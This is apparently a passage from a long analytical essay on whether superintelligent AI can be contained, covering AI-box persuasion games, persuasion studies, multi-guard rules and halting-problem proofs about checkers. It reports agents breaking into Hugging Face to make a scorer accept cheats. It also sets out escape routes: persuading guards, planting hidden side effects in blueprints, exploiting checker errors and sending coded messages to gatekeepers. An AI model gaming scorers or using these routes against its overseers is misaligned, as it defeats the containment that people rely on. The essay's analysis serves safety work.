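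Even an AI with a reason to get out won't necessarily try. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI would rationally attempt a takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success, and the same reasoning applies to escape. Suppose an AI could fully achieve its goal outside the box, and that its keepers would permanently shut it down if it tried to escape and failed. An attempt makes sense only if its chance of success is greater than the share of the goal the AI could achieve by staying inside. An AI that could achieve 90% of its goal inside would need a better than 90% chance of escaping. One that could achieve none of its goal inside would lose nothing by failing, so even a very small chance would justify an attempt.

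An impossible assignment gives an AI a surprisingly strong motive to break out. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had test problems they could not solve honestly and were trying to get the scorer to accept cheats. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the agents also did things just because they might be useful later, which is what instrumental convergence predicts.

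Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, once imagined a machine that seizes all the world's computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Claude didn't need to seize any computers to help find it. This is a counterexample of sorts, though it is only one case and a person was guiding the work. It shows that a task can be extremely hard for reasons other than confinement. It would be safer to say that confinement gets in the way of goals that an AI can't achieve well enough while confined.

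### Chess, or noughts and crosses?

Even an AI that strongly wants to escape has to find a way out. Leahy's comparison with Magnus Carlsen suggests that it would, because the better player wins at chess, but skill helps less in some other games.

In some tasks people are already so close to perfect that even a superintelligence would have little room to beat them. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 legal positions, and a child can learn never to lose. Even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out. *The Power of Intelligence* makes the general point that even unlimited cognitive ability doesn't imply unlimited skill.

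Arbital calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" if people can't anticipate its strategies. In the strong form, they wouldn't recognize a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cool house might think of bringing in river water, but they wouldn't understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. If a superintelligence knows things about computers or people that its keepers don't, they may be just as unable to understand some of its options.

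*Rich domain* calls a domain "rich" if people can't search it for all the best strategies and can't easily prove that a given outcome is out of reach. It orders examples from least to most rich: noughts and crosses as pure logic, chess and Go as pure logic, real-world noughts and crosses, the human brain, the internet and the real world. The real-world game, played on a physical machine, is richer than Go as pure logic because a player could bribe the opponent or change the marks while nobody is looking.

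It helps to ask which of these games a form of containment resembles. Suppose the drug company wants to stop its AI from sending out a copy of its own weights, which take up a terabyte. If the only outgoing connection carries a megabyte a day, a full copy would take a million days, or more than 2,700 years. Even compressed to a tenth of its size, the file would take more than 270 years. A more intelligent AI would face the same limit, so this case is like noughts and crosses. But the calculation holds only if the company has found every connection, and Lampson warned in 1973 that there was probably no rigorous way to do that.

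A firewall that lets the AI visit approved websites is more like chess. The rules are clear, but the firewall and the sites contain far too much software for anyone to check everything the AI could try. If a chemist reads the AI's answers, containment also depends on how a person responds, and whether an AI could persuade its guards needs separate evidence.

An AI might be able to plan an escape involving people even if it couldn't predict them well. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that there are ceilings on how well any mind could predict a human brain. But a reader's reply to *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that an expert pinball player doesn't predict every bounce. The player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it and away from the more chaotic parts of the table. An AI could similarly prepare for several things a guard might do without knowing which one the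 guard would choose.

The keepers can give an AI fewer ways to get out by removing connections, software and kinds of output, but this also makes it less useful. An AI that may answer only "yes" or "no" has fairly few ways to get out, but it can't provide a design for a new drug.

### "Control Inversion"

Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, makes a broader case in *Control Inversion* (2025). He argues that superintelligence would take power from its makers instead of giving them more, and that they could not keep it under what he calls meaningful human control. This has five requirements. An isolated computer meets some of them much better than others:

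| Aguirre's requirement | Would the drug company's air gap provide it? |
|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | No. The chemist may not understand the AI's work. |
| Goal modification | No. Isolation leaves the AI's goals as they were. |
| Behavioral boundaries | Yes, while the gap holds. |
| Decision override | Partly. The company can refuse to use an answer. |
| Emergency shutdown | Yes, while the AI runs only on that machine. |

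An AI could therefore fail Aguirre's test and still be contained. Aguirre also separates control from alignment. He told Clearer Thinking that employees may disagree completely with a chief executive and still do what they are told.

He argues that control fails for three reasons. Control is adversarial, so people would be competing against something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. Competition and economic pressure lead companies to hand over more and more decisions to AI. Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would differ so much from people in speed, complexity and depth of thought that human control of it would be either impossible or meaningless.

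He illustrates the difference in speed with a chief executive who experiences time fifty times more slowly than the company. While the executive sleeps for what feels like eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks. A one-hour meeting takes more than two days for the company. Anthropic's Jack Clark explains in his newsletter, *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025), that the staff develop well-meaning ways to work around their boss, because otherwise nothing would get done, and the company gradually takes over the decisions. Clark found this "quite persuasive".

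It is persuasive about supervision, but less so about barriers. An air gap doesn't have to react to anything, so it works equally well against a fast AI and a slow one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people who are supposed to intervene need enough information to recognize a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. They don't have to approve every action personally, it adds, because limited permissions and automated monitoring can handle some of the oversight. The slow executive could also require a signature for anything leaving the building. The company would lose much of the benefit of its speed, but the executive would still decide what went out.

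Complexity is a more serious problem than speed. An executive's signature means little if they can't understand the document, and more time doesn't help. So Aguirre's argument is strongest where people have to act on an AI's answers, and weakest where they only need to keep it from reaching something.

Aguirre claims that people would lose "regardless of initial constraints". Noughts and crosses is a counterexample to that as a general rule, but the claim may still hold for any box people would really build. He concedes that controlled superintelligence might be technically possible in theory, if developers used formally verified systems (ones whose properties have been proved mathematically) and expanded their abilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of how companies work now.

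### Does the AI have to succeed only once?

The last premise relies on probability. If each escape attempt has a chance *p* of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt, a thousand attempts give about a 63% chance of escape.

That calculation assumes the AI can fail 999 times without anyone responding. Suppose instead that the keepers notice one failed attempt in ten and permanently shut the AI down when they do. Its chance of ever escaping falls to about 1%, however many times it is willing to try. The AI now has to avoid being caught on every failed attempt, so the asymmetry partly favours the keepers.

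But the keepers have to be willing to stop running the AI. If they restart it every time they catch it and fix nothing, the chance of escape over a hundred rounds rises back to 63%. They may also feel unable to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that an organization can have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to keep essential services running without it. A very capable AI might also try only when it was almost sure to succeed, or get much better at hiding its failures. In either case, the figure of one in ten would be far too favorable to the keepers.

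### From getting out to taking power

An AI that escaped containment would still have to take control. People often argue that it could by using an analogy from Bostrom, who said in 2015 that gorillas now depend on what humans do because humans are more intelligent, and that machines more intelligent than us could be very powerful relative to us. Brock objects that the analogy depicts helplessness without showing how it would come about. Anyone making this argument needs to explain what the machine could do and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. Otherwise, the word "smarter" hides several separate claims, including that a machine better at tasks would also pursue a future of its own choosing.

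*Precedents for the Unprecedented* tries to supply the missing step by arguing that an agent better than people at planning, persuasion and coordination gains the leverage to take control of important resources and institutions. It points out that in history the stronger side has often dictated what happened next. This is at least a mechanism, but the stronger side in those cases already had people, land and weapons. A program that had just left a laboratory would need computers to run on, and would have to keep them while people tried to switch it off.

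Brock's objection therefore weakens the argument that escape leads to human extinction. It does much less to weaken the argument that an AI could escape, because escaping requires only enough skill to get past a particular set of defences. Brock accepts that software connected to important systems can do real damage.

### Can anyone build one?

The computer scientist and author Cal Newport went further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence, and that nobody knows how to create it or whether it is possible. If it is possible, he wrote, it is "many, many key technical innovations away". He called the idea that models will program better versions of themselves a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people avoid technical details.

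AI systems are measurably improving other AI systems, and they got much better at it within a year. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can take a model that anyone can download and improve it through further training. The best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026. *Import AI 468* reports that by August a system called Locus, which uses Anthropic's Opus 5, had scored 44.7% (Clark, 2026). With more computing power, Locus also trained models that together beat the version of Qwen3-1.7B that its human developers had tuned and released. However, Qwen3-1.7B is a small model, and improving it is a long way from designing a better Opus 5.

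The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came two months after Newport's essay, is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are nowhere near superhuman at anything important. But it doesn't prove that they will become better than people at everything. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but says that current models are still worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job.

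Patel argues that computers can check many results in AI research, as they can in mathematics, so models could become very good at it and then produce more general successors. The critic Cindy Wu replied that most of the work is turning vague aims into measurements that a model can't game. Patel suggested some possible measurements, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. These might work, but nobody has yet shown that improving such scores leads to an AI that can do everything a person can. Newport is right that superintelligence doesn't exist and may need new ideas, but his claim that nobody has any idea how to get there looks too strong.

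Containment also matters well before superintelligence. To get out of a sandbox, an AI has to be good at computer security, even if it is bad at tasks like editing videos. Security may be one of the areas where models improve fastest, because a computer can often check whether an attack worked. Newport himself considers the Hugging Face attack a good example of the harm to expect soon. He blames OpenAI for releasing agents into "poorly fenced digital wilds", which is a complaint about bad containment.

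## Could its human guards be talked round?

Any useful containment includes people, however good the technical barriers are. Besides the chemist who reads the AI's formulas, the drug company has a technician who looks after the isolated machine and a manager who can decide it no longer needs isolating. Any of them could undo the containment, even if the AI never finds a bug.

In 2002 Yudkowsky argued that no amount of security around the box would solve this, because "humans are not secure". He wrote that if a mind thought faster and better than a person, it could probably take over that person's mind through a text-only terminal. Some people replied that they could simply say no, so he invited them to test that against him.

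### The AI-box games

In the AI-box experiment, one player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who alone can let it out. They chat privately by text for at least two hours. The AI player may lie, but may not offer the gatekeeper anything outside the game, such as money. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may drop out of character and may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it.

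Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, promising him $10 if he held out. That July he played against David McFadzean and promised him $20. Both let him out. The players in those two games had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum length, and Yudkowsky wrote the fuller rules afterwards. He later played three more games against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped playing.

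The rules forbid the players to reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason was that anyone who read a transcript would say the argument wouldn't have worked on them. He is probably right, but the secrecy makes the games much weaker evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper gave way to something that would also work on a real guard, or just wanted other people to take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

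Justin Corwin also played the AI, in 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself. Bloom and Multicore write in *AI Boxing (Containment)* that he and Yudkowsky got out many times, but not every time. They don't say how many games Corwin won.

A player called Tuxedage won once as the AI in 2013, and once as the gatekeeper by persuading the AI player to concede. Tuxedage's *AI Box Experiment Update #3* then describes two losses as the AI. Each gatekeeper paid $300 to play and would have owed $750 for letting the AI out. One held out for two and a half hours, under a rule change that favoured him, and the other held out for five.

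Before these games, the gatekeepers put Tuxedage's chances of winning at 2% and under 1%, while Tuxedage put them at 90% and 85%. Tuxedage lost both games, which would have had only a 1.5% chance of happening if Tuxedage's estimates had been right. But both gatekeepers said they had come close to giving in, and they guessed that Tuxedage would beat an average person 80% or 90% of the time.

In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes giving in to a housemate called Ra after about four hours, with no money at stake. Datawitch had also thought losing was impossible. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* is a first-hand report of another win for the AI player.

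The amount of money at stake may affect whether the AI gets out. In the three games where the gatekeeper had at most $20 to lose, the AI got out every time. In five games where the gatekeeper risked hundreds or thousands of dollars, it got out once. This is weak evidence, because there are so few games and Tuxedage's earlier win as the AI may also have been played for money.

The published games also don't give a reliable success rate. The players chose to take part, and a commenter on Datawitch's post who had won as gatekeeper wondered whether people bother to report gatekeeper wins, since they seem predictable. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts the AI's success rate at about half but calls this hard to believe, because the world would look different if a few hours of talk could so often wear down a firm commitment. Another commenter on Datawitch's post similarly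 noted that prisoners have years to work on their guards and rarely escape. That comparison is fair if the AI is about as clever as its guards, but not if it is far cleverer.

The games refute the claim that no sensible person would ever release the AI, but they can't show how often a real guard would. The gatekeepers knew that nothing would happen if they released the AI, which made giving in easier. On the other hand, the AI was played by a person who had only a few hours, and a real guard might face a much more capable system on every shift. Carl Shulman, the gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in the third game, still supported boxing AIs where it makes sense.

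### How persuasive is AI now?

Researchers have tested AI persuasion on thousands of people, mostly by trying to change their political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single written message from it. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI moved opinions on British policy by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary people and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters were still about four points behind the AI after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against it.

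When the researchers went back to participants 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. This is only mildly reassuring for containment, because a guard might need to stay convinced for only a few minutes to approve something irreversible.

Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. A guard's sense that something is off may therefore be a poor guide to whether an AI's claims are false.

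When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's messages to about the length and pace of a debater's, it did no better than the coached debaters. A similar limit on a contained AI could protect its guards somewhat, but it would also make the AI less useful. The experiment tested current models, and a superintelligence might be much more persuasive under the same limits.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Conversations with an AI, lasting seven minutes on average, raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures, and the effect on signing came mainly from people who already supported the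 cause. If the same is true of guards, a guard who already thinks the restrictions are excessive is a bigger risk than one who believes in them.

AI had much less influence in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied 3,160 American voters who used a chatbot for everyday tasks (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved their opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

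The covert version had few chances to work because 40% of that group never saw the subject mentioned. A guard is less protected, since a guard's job is to read the AI's output. In that respect, a guard is more like the participants assigned to have the persuasive conversation.

### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

None of these experiments tried to get a trained operator to break a rule. The participants had no duty to resist and wouldn't lose their jobs if they changed their minds. In the comparison with debaters, nobody told them whether they were talking to an AI. Someone who signs a petition risks almost nothing, whereas a guard who released a dangerous AI could face dismissal or prosecution, and might believe that people would die. We can't use a 13-point shift on a policy question to calculate the chance that such a guard would give way.

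But a modest average effect can make a rare event much more likely. Suppose that willingness to break the rule follows a bell curve, and that only people four standard deviations above the average would do it, or about one guard in 32,000. If the AI moved everyone by 0.36 standard deviations, the share would rise to about one in 7,300, more than four times as many. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured guards' willingness on such a scale or knows how far a superintelligence could shift it.

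More seriously, the guard may not have to break any rule, as in Bostrom's example of the attractive blueprint with a hidden side effect. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with bad aims could sway the people auditing it. A commenter on Datawitch's post points out that AI companies already rely on employees to read a model's output and decide whether to let the model interact with the world.

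Under Yudkowsky's rules for the AI-box games, the AI doesn't win if the gatekeeper merely accepts a complex blueprint from it, even one that a real AI could obviously use to get loose. In this respect, the games were harder for the AI than escaping real containment would be. Training guards to refuse every request for release wouldn't prevent this kind of escape, since they would still have to accept some of the AI's work.

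### The two-person rule

The standard reply is that no single person should be able to open the box. Armed forces use a two-person rule for nuclear weapons, so that one disloyal or deceived officer can't launch them. If each guard has a 1% chance of giving way, and the guards decide independently, the chance that two guards both give way is one in 10,000, and the chance that three all do is one in a million.

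*AI in a box*, a forum discussion, proposes a stricter version. Several gatekeepers would talk to the AI as a group or not at all, and all would have to agree before releasing it. Ideally they would hold fervent and opposing beliefs, so that an appeal to one person's convictions would put off another. The proposal includes the caveat that a real AI might find a way to communicate with one or two of them in code.

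Yudkowsky suggested committee versions of his game in 2002 but said he didn't have time to run them. In one version, every gatekeeper can physically free the AI but is allowed to only if they all agree. With ten such guards, each with an independent 1% chance of giving way, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%, so adding guards makes this box less secure. A two-person rule has the same weakness unless the lock itself requires both people.

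Even with a proper lock, the guards may not be independent, because they may all see the same persuasive output. If half of each guard's 1% risk comes from messages that would convince anybody, the chance that all the guards give way can't fall below one in 200, however many there are. Choosing guards from different backgrounds might not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues divided people by characteristics such as demographics and politics, and found that the AI had a clear advantage over human persuaders in 45 of the 49 groups they examined. These results are averages, though, and don't show that any single message would convince everyone.

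A second guard helps more if they have something other than the AI's words to go on. Two chemists who read the same explanation of why a molecule is safe could make the same mistake. If one of them instead sees only toxicity test results from a laboratory the AI can't influence, a persuasive explanation won't affect that chemist's decision. Where no such test exists, the second guard may have only the argument that already convinced the first to judge by.

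## Does mathematics prove containment impossible?

A company worried that its human guards could be flattered or bribed might replace them with an automated checker that reads any code before the AI runs it and blocks whatever would hurt people. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no such checker can be right about every program. The proof is correct, but it rules out only this kind of containment, not others such as an air gap.

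The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, claims much more than the result it describes. By then, the researchers had narrowed their own claim. Their first draft, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), called containment impossible in principle, but in the published version they claim this only for "total containment". They add that approximate checks are possible, with an error rate that can be as small as you like but never zero.

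### The halting problem

The proof depends on a result Alan Turing published in the 1930s. Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers finishes, but one that starts at zero and keeps adding 1 until it reaches a negative number never does. The halting problem is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. Turing proved that the problem is undecidable, meaning no single program can give the right answer in every case.

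Suppose somebody had written such a program, called H. They could then write a second program, G, that takes the code of any program P and uses H to predict whether P would halt when given its own code as input. If H predicts that P would halt, G loops forever. Otherwise, G halts.

When G takes its own code as input, it loops forever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will loop forever. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

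Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare Turing's result to a library catalogue that records whether each book will ever have a sequel. One author decides to look up the entry for his own book and do the opposite, so no entry for that book can be right. The catalogue could still be right about all the others. Similarly, many programs are easy to classify, and Turing showed only that no single method classifies them all.

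### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm in five steps:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could examine any program and its input, and always tell correctly whether running it would hurt people.
2. Pick any program T and any input I, and suppose you want to know whether T halts on I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
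4. Running T hurts nobody, because it is only a calculation. So HaltHarm hurts people if T halts, and hurts nobody if T runs forever.
5. Run Harm on HaltHarm. The answer tells you whether T halts. Since this works for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The checker fails even though its task is easier than it would be in real life. In the proof, harm is a single known instruction in the code, so the checker doesn't need to understand medicine or politics to recognize it.

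*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 8 is 3 + 5. A program checks the even numbers one at a time and opens a safe if it finds one that breaks the rule. If the conjecture is true, the safe stays shut forever. To approve this program, a checker would have to prove the conjecture, which was still an open problem in November 2026. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps and the safe stayed shut, but that doesn't show that it always will.

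The Riemann hypothesis would have worked just as well until that same month, when Claude proved it. People now know that a program that opens the safe only if it finds a counterexample to the hypothesis will never open it. The halting problem is still undecidable, but an undecidable problem can have many cases that people can solve.

Watching the Goldbach program would catch it if it opened the safe. Pérez-Acle proves that leaks are harder to catch. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it has read. Two reports that match so far may differ in the next line, and if one stops producing output, an observer can't always tell whether it has ended or is just slow. No general method, even with unlimited time, catches every leaking program without also flagging some that don't leak. This is close to Lampson's confinement problem, and it doesn't even count leaks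 through timing.

So far the theorem covers a checker that must handle every possible program, but a company may have only one AI to check. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to that case by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. Checking one AI is then as hard as checking every program, because its input might include any T and I, with an instruction to do harm when the calculation ends. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

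### Recognizing a superintelligence

The paper's second result is that people might not know when a superintelligence has arrived. It follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, which covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others don't. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. If displaying superintelligence is such a property, no test can detect it in every case. The proof again uses a program that runs T on I, which looks like an ordinary long calculation, and starts behaving like a superintelligence only if T finishes.

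This is less alarming than it sounds. People find out whether a chess program is strong by playing against it, without a general method for analyzing its code. Similarly, if an AI keeps solving problems that defeat the best experts, people know it can solve them. But nobody can show in general that an unimpressive program will stay unimpressive. This limits Bostrom's tripwires, though they are more likely to fail for ordinary reasons, such as testers never setting the right task.

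### All programs, or just this one?

The theorem is not specific to AI. Someone could write HaltHarm as a word processor macro, so no checker can be right about every macro, yet people still open documents. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this point. They say that nobody can prove that launching a phone app won't lead to nuclear war, but that people are confident enough to use their phones anyway. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

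A month after the paper appeared, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

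This reply leaves open the possibility of proving things about one particular AI. It doesn't fully address the assumption that a superintelligence could run any program, so CSER also suggests designing the AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. That restriction could make an AI less useful. The drug company's agent is useful partly because it writes and runs its own simulations, and the company would have to limit it to kinds of program that people know how to analyze. CSER also concedes that an AI could be predictable in principle but too complex to predict in practice.

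According to CSER, it takes deliberate effort to write a program that nobody could predict even in principle. This is reassuring about ordinary software, but less so about an AI that behaves like Leahy's adversary, because it might make that effort. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs designed to defeat the checker, and found that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

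A small error rate could therefore be misleading. Suppose a checker wrongly clears one program in a billion. An AI that submitted a million programs without trying to fool the checker would have about a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful one through. If the AI could work out which programs the checker wrongly clears, it would need to submit only one.

### Refusing whatever the checker can't clear

Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the paper, said in the press release that the containment algorithm would be "unusable". That is fair if the algorithm has to give a correct verdict on every program. But the theorem doesn't rule out a checker that runs only the programs it can prove safe and refuses all others, including any it hasn't cleared by a deadline. Such a checker would never let a harmful program through.

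A checker that never clears an unsafe program must also refuse some safe ones. Pérez-Acle proves that if the checker's rulebook is *n* bits long, at least one of the safe programs it refuses is about *n* bits long. A checker with a one-megabyte rulebook will therefore refuse at least one safe program of about a megabyte. A longer rulebook can clear more safe programs, but never all of them.

How much this matters depends on what the checker refuses. The drug company loses nothing if it can't run the Goldbach program, but it could lose a great deal if the checker blocks a new kind of simulation that would have found the right molecule. The company could make the AI attach a proof of safety to each program, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that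 the AI then couldn't take safe actions whose proofs were too complex for the checker.

A cautious checker protects people without solving the halting problem, but it doesn't meet the paper's definition of containment, which requires the control strategy to stop harmful actions and allow all others.

### Real computers are finite

Turing's proof assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *M* bits of memory has 2^*M* possible states. If it gets no new input, it must either stop within 2^*M* steps or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. A checker that waited long enough could therefore find out whether the computer would ever do a given harmful thing.

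This makes the question decidable, but answering it would usually take too long to be useful. A computer with only 300 bits of memory, enough for about 37 characters of text, has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that only about 2^80 states need checking. Even that would take two weeks at a billion billion checks per second.

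The company could instead ask only whether a program is safe for its first year of running. Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit makes every such question decidable, but also that any checker that is always right must take nearly the whole limit on some programs. Checking a program for a year of running could therefore take about a year. The company might accept that delay for a very important program, if it could first run the program in isolation with exactly the same inputs.

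Melo and colleagues add that verifying one computer takes a much larger computer, which would need an even larger one to verify it. Gumbau Mezquita compares checking a single finite system to solving chess, which is finite but has around 10^44 positions. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 makes a guarantee covering every possible finite machine undecidable. The drug company needs a guarantee for only one machine, so the undecidability result matters to it mainly if the AI can keep redesigning itself or moving to new hardware.

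### A box doesn't have to predict harm

An air gap blocks harmless and harmful messages alike, so the company never has to tell them apart. Similarly, if the laboratory robot has a lock that only a person with a key can open, the company doesn't have to predict whether the AI's code would ever try to start the robot, because the lock would stop the attempt.

The proof relies on isolation. Step 4 requires that running T be harmless, and Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that a Turing machine, the abstract computer in Turing's proof, is isolated from the external world. If HaltHarm ran on a machine with no way to do the harmful act, the checker's question would have an easy answer for every program. The theorem therefore can't show that isolation fails, and whether an air gap isolates a real computer is an engineering question.

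Alfonseca and colleagues' objection to complete isolation is the familiar one that it could waste the AI's benefits. That is about usefulness, not computability.

Prediction matters again once the chemist wants to use an answer. If the answer is a program, the theorem applies to that program, and Leahy's advice not to run code from GPT-17 makes sense. If the answer is a molecule, the halting problem has little to do with whether the molecule is safe.

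### Can anyone prove that an AI is aligned?

Bostrom's answer to unreliable containment was to give the AI human values, but the same mathematics limits what people can prove about its values. Melo and colleagues imagine that a perfect "judge" already exists, a program that approves or rejects any output according to human values. Even then, no verifier could tell, for every possible AI, whether the judge would approve of everything it did. Someone could build an AI that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts, just as G does with H.

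Undecidability is therefore no reason to prefer alignment to containment. If anything, it favours containment, because an air gap can work without a proof of how the AI's code will behave, whereas proving alignment requires one.

To make alignment provable, Melo and colleagues recommend building AI from parts and operations already proved safe, instead of training a model and checking it afterwards. They also want every AI to be certain to halt. An ordinary neural network is already certain to halt when computing a single output, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input is *L* bits long, a checker could try all 2^*L* possible inputs, but for a 100-character prompt, at eight bits per character, that would take more than 10^240 trials.

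An agent is harder to check because it uses the model in a loop, which may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest either a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps or a penalty that grows with time until stopping is the best choice. The counter is more dependable because the penalty works only if the agent actually tries to maximize its score. Either could also stop a long search for a drug before it succeeds.

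A guarantee that an AI will halt makes its alignment decidable, but Melo and colleagues note that it doesn't make the checking practical or the AI aligned. An agent can do a lot of damage in ten steps and then halt as designed.

Their more practical proposal is to run the judge on each output and replace anything it rejects with a harmless dummy answer. This would work for any model that halts, if people had the judge. For the drug company, the judge would have to compute whether a molecule is safe in patients, which nobody can do reliably. The filter also doesn't change the AI's goals, so it is closer to containment than to alignment as those terms are usually used.

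Gumbau Mezquita objects that a proof about today's AI may not hold after the AI modifies itself, and shows that no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a change will preserve safety. This is a fair warning about recursive self-improvement. But Gumbau Mezquita's further claim, that an algorithm can certify a system as permanently safe only if its behaviour has stopped changing, is too strong. A program that alternates forever between two safe behaviours is easy to prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that the impossibility may disappear if designers permit only a small, fixed set of modifications, though this would somewhat reduce the AI's ability to improve.

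*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from Turing's and Gödel's theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Whether that is true depends on what "powerful" means. Ordinary programming languages can express every computation, including the unpredictable ones, but people still write predictable programs in them.

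### Yampolskiy's broader claim

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy goes further than any of these theorems, arguing from evidence in several fields that people can't fully control advanced AI. He also points out that nobody has formally proved that they can. The lack of such a proof is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible.

Haider sets out several of his arguments, including one about the order "Disobey this order", which an AI can't obey without disobeying it. Haider takes this as a sign that absolute control is impossible in theory. No AI can obey every possible order, but neither can a soldier, and the drug company doesn't need to give contradictory orders.

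Another argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic which implies that a consistent formal system can't in general prove that everything it proves is true. Haider describes an AI called Deep Thought 1.0 that acts only when it can prove the consequences will be good. It has to design a more powerful successor but can't prove that the successor's reasoning will always be reliable. This is a serious problem if the AI is to hand over control permanently. It could still check the successor's proofs one at a time, but that would give up much of the benefit of a more powerful successor.

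Gumbau Mezquita agrees with much of Yampolskiy's conclusion but says that Yampolskiy introduced the term "unverifiability" broadly and informally, to cover proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents. The breadth is a problem because these cases differ. Failing to verify software may mean that a proof would take too long, that nobody has found one yet, or that no general method exists. Only the last is undecidability, and as CSER argued about Alfonseca's theorem, proofs about particular systems may still be possible.

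Haider also sets a very high standard for "complete control", requiring that people can predict everything the AI does and ensure that it meets the safety requirements in every possible situation. Nobody has that kind of control over a car, an employee or a power station. Haider recommends giving up on perfect control and focusing on detecting and limiting harmful behaviour, a much milder conclusion than Leahy's. That approach would be enough if the remaining risk were small, but nobody knows how large the risk would be for a superintelligence, and these theorems don't estimate it.

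Yampolskiy's doubts about verification had led him to a different recommendation in 2012. According to Alfonseca and colleagues, he suggested never letting an AI out of its box. If nobody can verify that an AI is safe to release, that is a reason to keep it confined, provided engineers can build a box it can't escape.

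## What can security engineering do?

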